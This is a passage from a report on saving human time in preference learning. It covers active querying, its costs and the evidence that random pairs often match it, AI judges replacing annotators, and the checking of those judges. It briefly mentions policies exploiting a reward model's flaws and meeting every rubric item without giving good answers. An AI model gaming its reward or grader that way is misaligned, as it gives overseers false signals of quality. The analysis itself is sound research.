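where P(A) and P(B) are the predicted chances of each choice, averaged over the candidate rewards. The score peaks at 0.5 when both chances are 50%. Two identical movements always meet this condition, so the best possible question by this measure is one that teaches nothing. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the method had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other pair before it found an identical one.

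Information gain gives a score of zero to questions that compare identical movements, and it favours questions whose answers the program cannot predict but the person can give easily. It doesn't need a separate measure of easiness, and it takes about as much computing as volume removal. Information gain led to faster learning in several simulated environments, and people who answered questions about a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, found the questions it chose easier.

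Picking the best next question each time comes reasonably close to the best series of questions, but isn't guaranteed to produce it. A theorem in the paper shows that if a program picks questions this way and asks three times as many as an ideal series, it gets at least 95% as much information. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible questions and exact calculations.

The same framework can also determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In the chatbot example, suppose the penalty is 0.2 bits per question. The first question is worth asking because its gain is 0.71 bits, but a second one about length is not, because its gain is 0.17 bits. The penalty can reflect the person's time or how many similar questions they have already answered. The framework doesn't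 determine how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, so somebody still has to decide that.

### Building a question instead of searching for one

How well information gain selects questions depends on the assumptions about how people make mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger difference in reward always makes the answer more reliable, so a program that uses it tends to ask people to compare very different options. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that such options are hard to compare too, because they have too little in common. In their model, each option's value to the person becomes noisier the further the option is from the person's ideal.

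Take a robot that has to learn how far to stay from someone who would ideally like 110 centimetres. The program's current best estimate is 100. With the model's noise setting at 0.5, the person chooses the option closer to their ideal this often:

| Distances offered | Closer option chosen |
|---|---|
| 99 cm or 101 cm | 63% |
| 90 cm or 110 cm | 88% |
| 0 cm or 200 cm | 63% |

The last row shows a weakness of the assumption. Most people would easily reject a robot that touches them, even if two metres is further than they want. Options that differ in many ways at once, such as a poem and a summary, may be harder to compare, but none of the paper's three experiments measured how confident people were.

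An ordinary active method scores every pair in a pool, or 124,750 pairs for 500 items. Nadagouda and colleagues instead use the model to calculate the best question directly. Their program represents the options as points in a space and finds the direction in which its estimate of the person's ideal is least certain. It then places two options along that direction, on opposite sides of the estimate. A short search sets the distance between them so that they are neither too similar nor too different.

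This works well when any point in the space is a valid option, as with the settings of a robot's controller. In tests on a simulated mobile robot, questions built this way led to smaller path-following errors than questions from a pool or random settings. Text is harder because a point halfway between two summaries is not a readable summary. For a dataset of Reddit summaries, the program had to look for existing pairs that resembled the ideal question. It first used a quick check to narrow the pool to 20% or 60% of the pairs, then calculated the information gain of those that remained. It predicted one user's choices about as well as a full search, in much less time. Compared with other active methods, the method therefore mainly saved computing and did not need fewer human answers.

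### Google DeepMind's experiment

The largest reported saving for a language model comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose work on fresh labels and projected savings came up in the previous section. They trained their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects, with one choice per prompt. They then tested it on 1,000 new prompts against the starting model. Besides the offline, periodic and online versions already described, they tested one that used active querying:

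| Version | Model that wrote the answers | How the pair was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random |
| Periodic | A model retrained every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | A model updated every 64 choices | Two of 16 answers, at random |
| Information-directed | A model updated every 64 choices | The two of 16 answers with the most disagreement |

For the information-directed version, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model, each started from a different random point, to give 100 estimates of what people might prefer. These networks shared the main body of the reward model and increased its size by less than 5%. For every prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The program picked the pair for which the predicted chance of one answer being preferred to the other varied most across the 100 networks.

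With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched the offline version's results with 200,000. This tenfold saving is larger than the two- to fivefold gains the paper reports for earlier methods in tests on a narrower range of prompts. At one minute per choice, it would cut the human work from 3,333 hours to 333.

Active querying accounts for only part of the saving, since the full method also benefited from fresh labels and several changes to training. In ordinary online training, each answer receives a signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. The policy becomes more likely to write answers with a positive signal and less likely to write those with a negative one. After some number of updates, its performance collapsed. One of the training changes, called an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.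 Learning more slowly or going back to an earlier version of the model gave worse results. A version that trained the policy without a reward model also did worse.

The paper plots these effects but does not quantify how much each contributed to the saving. Comparing the online and information-directed versions is the fairest test of active querying, because both used fresh answers and the nudge. In that comparison, choosing pairs by disagreement clearly helped. The information-directed version also had a more complex final stage in its reward model, but the team found that this stage did not improve the other versions.

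As in the results on fresh labels, the reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made every choice. Google had trained it on real human feedback, and the experiment drew each choice at random with probabilities based on its scores, so this simulated annotator could pick the worse of two similar answers, as people do. Unlike people, it did not tire or need time to read. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to people because this reward model is much larger than Gemma and its choices are more complex. But that complexity does not reproduce the disagreements between annotators or the shortcuts they take. The same reward model also judged the final answers, so the test could not show whether the policy had learned to exploit its flaws.

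The selected pairs may also take longer to read. In one example from the paper, a question about an article on the gold standard, the pair with the least disagreement consisted of two nearly identical sentences, about 60 words in total, which take 15 seconds to read at an average speed. The pair with the most disagreement had about 250 words, including lists of reasons, and takes 63 seconds. The simulation counted each pair as one choice, regardless of length. The team chose this example because it was extreme, and most selected pairs may not be so much longer. Even if every selected pair took four times as long to judge, a tenfold cut in questions would still save 60% of the human time.

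### The thousandfold projection

The tenfold saving is a measured result, while the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. To project further, Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the results of the offline and information-directed versions:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number of choices at which the curve starts, with a win rate of 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Extending both curves produced the projection mentioned earlier, in which 1 million well-chosen labels match 1 billion from the other method. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends to 5 times that number for the well-chosen labels and 5,000 times for the others.

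A small change in the curves greatly changes the estimated saving at 1 million choices. The two claims, that 20,000 choices match 200,000 and that 1 million match 1 billion, imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the saving at 1 million choices would be about 70-fold instead of 1,000-fold. If b were the same for both versions, the saving would stay at tenfold.

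The curve also relies on the assumption that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. If the offline version stopped improving before it reached 1 billion choices, it might never reach the same win rate, and no single number would describe the saving. A developer planning a budget should use the tenfold figure after checking it with real annotators.

### When random questions do as well

Early tests with neural networks found that active querying did not always beat random selection. Christiano and colleagues found that their disagreement method performed worse than random selection on some tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tried the same kind of uncertainty estimate on Atari games. It did no better than random selection and slowed reward model updates, so they chose clips at random.

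*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with direct preference optimisation, and AI judges labelled new pairs during training, chosen either at random or by active selection. With the small Qwen3 model and a strong reward model as judge, both versions won 50% to 60% of comparisons with their starting model, with no significant difference between them. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse. Each round of active selection and training also took about 20 times as long.

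Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile models more stable without making labels more efficient. When they trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities. Its average score on standard tests fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, but barely changed with active selection. The damage varied widely from run to run, and the gap between the two methods was far smaller with Qwen3 and Llama models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.

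Their study tested only one selection method, which differed from DeepMind's in an important way. It first picked the prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then picked the two answers to each with the largest gap in predicted reward. A large gap means that the model already predicts a clear winner, so the label will often confirm what it has learned. The method did not select for disagreement about what people prefer. The result is therefore good evidence against this method, but much weaker evidence against selecting questions by information gain.

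Pairs of answers with a large gap in quality can still be useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested several methods of selecting answer pairs for preference datasets. Two came from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option through a series of head-to-head contests. These two methods found high-quality answers, but the resulting datasets worked even worse than random ones, because two excellent answers offer little contrast to learn from. Methods that aimed for a clear difference in quality between the two answers did much better.

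Bıyık and colleagues argue that a good question is easy for the person to answer. The difference between the options should be clear to the annotator, but the reward model should not yet be able to predict the answer. A method that selects only closely matched options makes the questions too hard, while one that selects only options with large predicted gaps risks asking questions whose answers the model can already predict.

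Whether active selection helps also depends on how the program estimates its own uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection using five ways of estimating uncertainty. Active selection was significantly better with three of them, including an ensemble of separate networks. It did not help with dropout, which creates variation by switching off random parts of one network, and it only matched random selection with the paper's own method. Active selection can therefore fail because the uncertainty estimates are poor, even if the idea is sound.

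There is also a theoretical reason why random pairs are hard to beat. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is at most e^η times as likely as the starting model to give any particular answer, where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. The starting model therefore already produces every answer the best policy would give, at least occasionally. Sampling from the current policy and the starting model is then enough to learn efficiently, without a bonus for uncertain answers. But the limit grows quickly, from 2.7 at η = 1 to 148 at η = 5, and the guarantee weakens by the same factor. When training has to move the policy a long way, good answers may be too rare to find by chance.

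Some methods respond to that problem by changing which answers the policy writes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus for answers unlike those in past comparisons. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another model making the choices, the gains were modest:

| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts |
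|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Best earlier bonus | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| New bonus | 74.1% | 92.8% |
| New bonus at double strength | 72.4% | 89.6% |

Doubling the strength of the bonus wiped out the gain and left the model worse on general prompts than with no bonus. A developer would have to train the model several times to find the right strength, and each run with fresh human labels would use up some of the hours the method was supposed to save.

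*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports more favourable results, with consistent gains over existing methods on real preference datasets and simulated data. It also proves that the number of labels its method needs has a limit that depends on how hard the problem is. Together, these studies do not support a general rule that active querying saves labels, so a project has to test it against random pairs on its own task.

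### Ranking under a fixed budget

Ranking a fixed set of outputs is easier than training a reward model, and adaptive methods do well at it. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and tested ways to choose which pairs to compare when the number of comparisons is limited. The standard approach picked pairs at random and fitted the Bradley-Terry model. The main alternatives were based on Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar scores in each round.

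With about 550 comparisons, or 11 per item, only the full Swiss methods consistently beat the standard approach. Starting with random pairs and switching to Swiss rounds halfway did worse than the standard approach. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, paired the items whose comparisons were hardest to predict. It stopped when no informative pairs remained, on average after fewer than 2,500 comparisons, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that random pairs needed to overtake it.

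Swiss InfoGain scores a pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins, rather than by the full formula for information gain. Like the score used in volume removal, this is highest for two equally good items. Close pairs are useful in a ranking because they settle the order of neighbouring items. However, the simulated annotators answered every pair at the same speed, whereas people usually take longer over close pairs. If each of the 2,500 comparisons took 50% longer than a random one, the saving in time would still be 79%, down from 86%.

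The saving may not carry over to training a reward model, which has to score answers that nobody has compared and so needs data covering many different prompts and answers. A ranking method saves comparisons by returning to the same 100 items repeatedly. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their methods as a way to prepare better data for a reward model, but they do not test whether a model trained on that data improves.

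### What choosing questions adds to the cost

The usual measure of success, the number of labels saved, leaves out the time people spend waiting and any extra time they need for harder questions. Active querying saves annotator-hours only if

N(active) × (t(active) + waiting time) < N(random) × t(random)

where N is the number of questions and t is the time per judgement. A developer can prepare random pairs in advance, so their waiting time is close to zero. An active method often has to process earlier answers before it can choose the next question.

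If the annotator has to wait four seconds while each question is chosen, someone who judges robot clips in four seconds spends eight on each question, so active querying has to halve the number of questions to break even. For an annotator who needs 419 seconds to judge two long answers, a 1% cut in questions would make up for the delay. If the selected pairs also take 50% longer to judge, the number of questions has to fall by at least a third in either case.

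Developers can reduce the waiting by asking questions in batches. DeepMind's method updated its models after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices would require about 313 updates. If 64 annotators each judged one pair per batch, they would all wait for the slowest person and then for the update. They could start on the next batch in the meantime, but its questions would come from slightly outdated models. Larger batches cause fewer delays, but the program has to choose every question in a batch before any answers arrive, and several may cover the same point.

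Computing costs matter most when labels are cheap. Suppose that one round of training costs $1 in computing with random pairs and $20.20 with active selection. These prices are invented, but their ratio is in line with the slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured. A batch of 64 general labels costs about $95 at the earlier estimate of $1.49 each, so active selection has to cut the number of batches by 17% to pay for itself. With doctors' labels at $37.50 each, a batch costs $2,400 and a cut of less than 1% is enough. The same pattern holds whenever people cost more than machines, so active selection is most likely to save money when the labels come from slow, expensive experts.

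Choosing questions that are informative for the robot may also affect how the annotator sees the system. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that such questions can look arbitrary or misleading to the person answering them. Someone whose robot has just asked about two strange, inefficient movements may conclude that it has learned nothing from their earlier answers. A hired annotator can ignore that impression, but someone teaching a robot at home may stop answering.

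## Letting AI systems give some of the judgements

Active querying cuts the number of questions people answer. The other main way to save human hours is AI feedback, in which a model picks the better of two outputs and developers train on its choice instead of a person's. The model answers in seconds for a few cents or less, but people still have to write the criteria and check that the model applies them correctly.

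### How a model labels a pair

Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 in a project called Constitutional AI, which trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then compared the two kinds of label directly. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge, and labelled each pair as follows:

1. The judge receives written instructions on what makes a good output, then the source text and the two outputs, numbered 1 and 2.
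2. It writes a short explanation of which output is better.
3. A program adds the explanation to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word.
4. The program repeats the process with the outputs in the opposite order and averages the two results.

The last step corrects for position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. If the judge gives answer A a 70% chance when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label for A is the average, 60%.

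The reward model learns from this label through the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would from a person's choice. The penalty is a weighted sum over both outcomes, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but training is otherwise the same. The penalty is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, which means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An AI label can therefore record that a pair was close, which a person's click cannot.

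On summaries of Reddit posts, the AI judge matched human choices 78.0% of the time, while people matched each other an estimated 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. In conversations, the judge with the best instructions agreed with people 69.1% of the time on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. Smaller judges did worse on the summaries, at 73.8% and 62.7%.

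Human evaluators then compared policies trained on each kind of label:

| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was significant. For these tasks, AI labels replaced human ones without a visible loss. Training on both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone. The evaluations still required about 18,000 human ratings.

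### What an AI label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's price, although PaLM 2 had made the labels in their experiments. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Each label needed two passes, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and each label covered a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. Neither figure included setting up the work or training annotators.

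The table applies the same token counts to newer models, using price lists from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Price of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in 2023 | $30 / $60 | $57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.23 |

A thousand one-minute judgements by general annotators cost $1,250 at the price worked out earlier. That is about 55 times the price of Astra's labels and 5,500 times the price of Luna's.

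These prices change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by roughly 80%. GPT-6 Luna costs about half that reduced price. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a later price list, already includes GPT-6.2 models.

The price also depends on how a developer runs the judge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, batch processing halves the price of work that can wait. Longer reasoning raises it. For example, if Astra wrote 1,000 tokens before each answer instead of 61, a label would cost about 12 cents, which is still a tenth of the price of a minute of a person's time.

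At these prices, a developer can have every output scored during training, which was impractical when people did the scoring. With 800 tokens of input per output, Astra could score InstructGPT's 256,000 outputs for about $2,000 and Luna for about $20. Lee and colleagues tested this approach by having a small judge rate each new output from 1 to 10, with no reward model in between. In 60% of comparisons, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained on the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that the judge scores the policy's current outputs, so training doesn't rely on labels for older ones.

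### The same job done by crowdworkers and models

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, measured both costs on one job: finding and classifying errors in 1,200 short texts that language models had written from weather, smartphone and football data. The team tested 230 crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, and 50 qualified.

| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 texts | Time per text | Agreement with crowdworkers |
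|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129.1 s | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9.0 s | 0.30 |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 21.8 s | 0.33 |

The cheapest model, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost 139 times less than the crowdworkers. The agreement score (F1) is 1 when two annotators mark the same passages and assign them the same types of error, and 0 when nothing matches. Scores were only about 0.3, but these models mostly agreed with a crowdworker as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

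The crowdworkers' own marks served as the reference, so the scores do not show who was right. The researchers themselves therefore judged samples of the annotations. On this task, they rated 49 of 108 crowdworker annotations (45%) and 52 of 108 annotations from six models (48%) as correct. The models were far cheaper and similar in quality, but about half of the annotations from either source were not fully correct.

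The models compared less well with experts in a second task, which was to find 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. On a different agreement scale, where 1 is again perfect, experts had scored 0.31 with each other, and the best model scored 0.20 with them.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

If a model labels most pairs well, people can spend their time on the ones it gets wrong. Lambert describes projects that send a set of difficult items to people and most of the data to AI judges.

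Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs, which make up four fifths of a dataset, and on 60% of the hard ones, while people are right on 80% of both. The judge alone would get 88% of the labels right, and people alone would get 80%. Sending only the hard pairs to people would raise this to 92%. With Astra as the judge, each label would then cost about $0.27 on average, compared with $1.25 for a person. Sending pairs to people improves accuracy only where the judge makes more mistakes than they do, so if people were also right on only 60% of the hard pairs, paying them would gain nothing.

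The difficulty is finding the hard pairs without knowing the right answers. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with a reward model that learns which labels look wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following written criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, a program subtracts the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose.
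4. The program ranks all the pairs by this gap.

A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero means the label conflicts with that pattern or the reward model has learned no clear pattern for such pairs. If GPT-4o chose answer A, but the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, the gap is −0.5 and the label is suspect.

The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically, and people label the next most suspect pairs. The team then trains a new reward model on these labels and the AI labels that look reliable, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. It includes each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. The new reward model produces a new ranking, and the process repeats.

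Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs) and a set of Reddit summaries (93,000 pairs). In every round, people's labels covered 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labelled all the pairs, and the team trained a policy on them.

| Measure | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with a human label | 6% | 7% |
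| Accuracy with GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy's win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Labelling targeted pairs by hand gave better results than labelling every pair. At one minute per judgement, the human labels for HH-RLHF would take 161 hours instead of 2,683.

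However, the study involved no new human annotators and instead used labels already in the datasets. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which came to 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. They did this because both datasets contain many annotation errors. A policy trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels won more often than one trained on the original labels (55.7% against 51.0%).

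The change also made the test easier. A reward model could easily predict the simulated annotator's answers, which were consistent and unaffected by fatigue. Real people would label the hardest pairs, where they make the most mistakes, and the method would repeat each mistake four times. Hard pairs also take longer to label. If they took twice as long as average, 6% of the labels would take 12% of the time. The 6% to 7% figure is therefore a best case that nobody has confirmed with human annotators.

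Choosing the right pairs for people to label was also not enough to raise accuracy much. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first judge, accuracy on HH-RLHF started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 75.7% with no human labels and 75.8% with human labels alone. The full method, which also repeated the human labels and removed doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7%.

This way of finding errors misses any mistake that the first judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o always chose the more confident of two answers, the reward model would learn to do the same, and those labels would look reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs for HH-RLHF. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily miss a slight bias.

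### Written standards as stored effort

An AI judge needs a written standard, and writing one takes human time. The standard can be a known answer or a set of tests for mathematics and code, or a rubric written by an expert for other tasks. Either way, the expert works out the standard once, and the AI judge can then use it to grade any number of outputs.

How well an AI system's judgements match people's depends partly on its instructions. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from their prompt, agreement with the researchers' own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. They recommend explaining how to handle ambiguous cases. Adding examples is less reliable. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, adding eight examples to detailed instructions reduced agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

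A written standard saves time once the hours it has saved exceed the hours spent writing it. If it takes W hours to write and saves s hours per output, grading n outputs saves n × s hours, so it pays off when

n > W / s

Suppose guidelines like those of Kasner and colleagues take 20 hours to write and test. A crowdworker needed 129.1 seconds per text, so the time saved would make up for those 20 hours after about 560 texts. If people still check one text in ten, the saving per text falls by a tenth and it takes about 620 texts.

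The calculation in money can be quite different, because the person who writes the rubric may earn much more than the people whose judgements it replaces. Twenty hours of a doctor's time cost $5,400 at the $270 an hour used earlier. If the rubric replaces doctors' judgements at $31.50 each, it pays for itself after about 170 judgements. If it replaces general annotators' judgements at $1.25 each, it takes about 4,300. Both figures ignore the small cost of running the judge.

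A rubric may also apply to only one question. The lawyers in an earlier study took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document, so a rubric that takes an hour to write saves time only if it is used on at least 13 documents. Reinforcement learning can quickly produce that many answers to one question, but a company that grades one answer per question would lose time by writing a separate rubric for each.

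W should include the time spent on later revisions. A rubric may need revising because a policy can learn to meet every item in it without giving a good answer. If the 20-hour guidelines needed three revisions of five hours each, their break-even point would rise from about 560 texts to about 980.

### AI judges of robot behaviour

Replacing people would save even more time in robotics, where each comparison can require watching two full clips. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to compare videos of different policies doing the same task from the same starting position. The model compares descriptions of the two videos under fixed criteria and has to pick one. The Bradley-Terry model then turns these choices into a ranking. A written description may leave out a small jerk or near miss that a person watching the video could notice.

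General-purpose models are still weak at judging robot tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) finds that they are far better at judging text or images. Liang and colleagues compared their specially trained reward model, Robometer, with an earlier method that shows GPT-5-mini only the last frame of each recording. Robometer's accuracy was 27.0% higher on pairs that differed in quality and 32.4% higher on pairs that showed different tasks.

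Robometer's advantage probably comes partly from receiving the full video and partly from its training on robots, but this comparison cannot separate the two. The correct answers came from task instructions and quality labels attached to the recordings, so the comparison did not test individual users' preferences.

### Individual preferences and shared errors

An AI judge needs some information from a person before it can apply that person's preferences, but it can get more use out of a small amount of information. For example, a language model turned short comments from people with paralysis into rules for a robot.

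AI labels can also pass the judge's errors on to the policy. A model that wrongly treats a drug dose as safe may both recommend the dose and approve answers that include it. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify such biases. They consider carefully trained human experts the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

A judge can still improve a policy that shares its weaknesses. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and human evaluators preferred the trained policy's replies 66% of the time. Judging a reply is often easier than writing one, but this does not help when the model has the same fact wrong in both roles.

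One reply to these objections is that human labels have serious faults too. Annotators contradict their own earlier choices, and Kasner and colleagues found that fewer than half of their crowdworkers' annotations were fully correct. Reversing a quarter of the human labels in HH-RLHF produced a better policy. Annotators can also err systematically, for example by preferring longer answers.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", meaning that people make many errors but the errors tend to point in different directions. Collecting more opinions therefore helps. If five annotators each err independently 20% of the time, their majority choice is right 94% of the time. Repeated answers from one AI judge help less because they tend to share the same mistakes. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 answers from their judge, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between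 72.8% and 76.2%, possibly because the added randomness led to worse explanations.

A 2026 review of RLHF, subtitled *A Statistical Perspective*, treats AI labels as a possibly biased substitute for human ones. It describes methods that combine many AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data and, under certain conditions, provably recover human preferences.

### The human labels needed to check a judge

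A developer can measure a judge's agreement with people only by collecting human labels. To estimate an agreement rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an agreement rate of about 80% to within 3 percentage points takes 683 human judgements. That is 11 annotator-hours at one minute per judgement, or 80 hours for long answers at 419 seconds each. This is a small share of what a full human dataset would need, but it covers only one kind of task. Estimating the rate separately for ten subjects, with the same margin for each, would take 6,830 judgements.

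Agreement is also hard to interpret when the human labels contain errors. Suppose people are wrong on 20% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 78%. The judge's error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if it is right on every pair that people get wrong, to 42%, if it repeats all of their mistakes. More labels of the same quality would not narrow that range, so at least some of the checks need experts with enough time to look things up.
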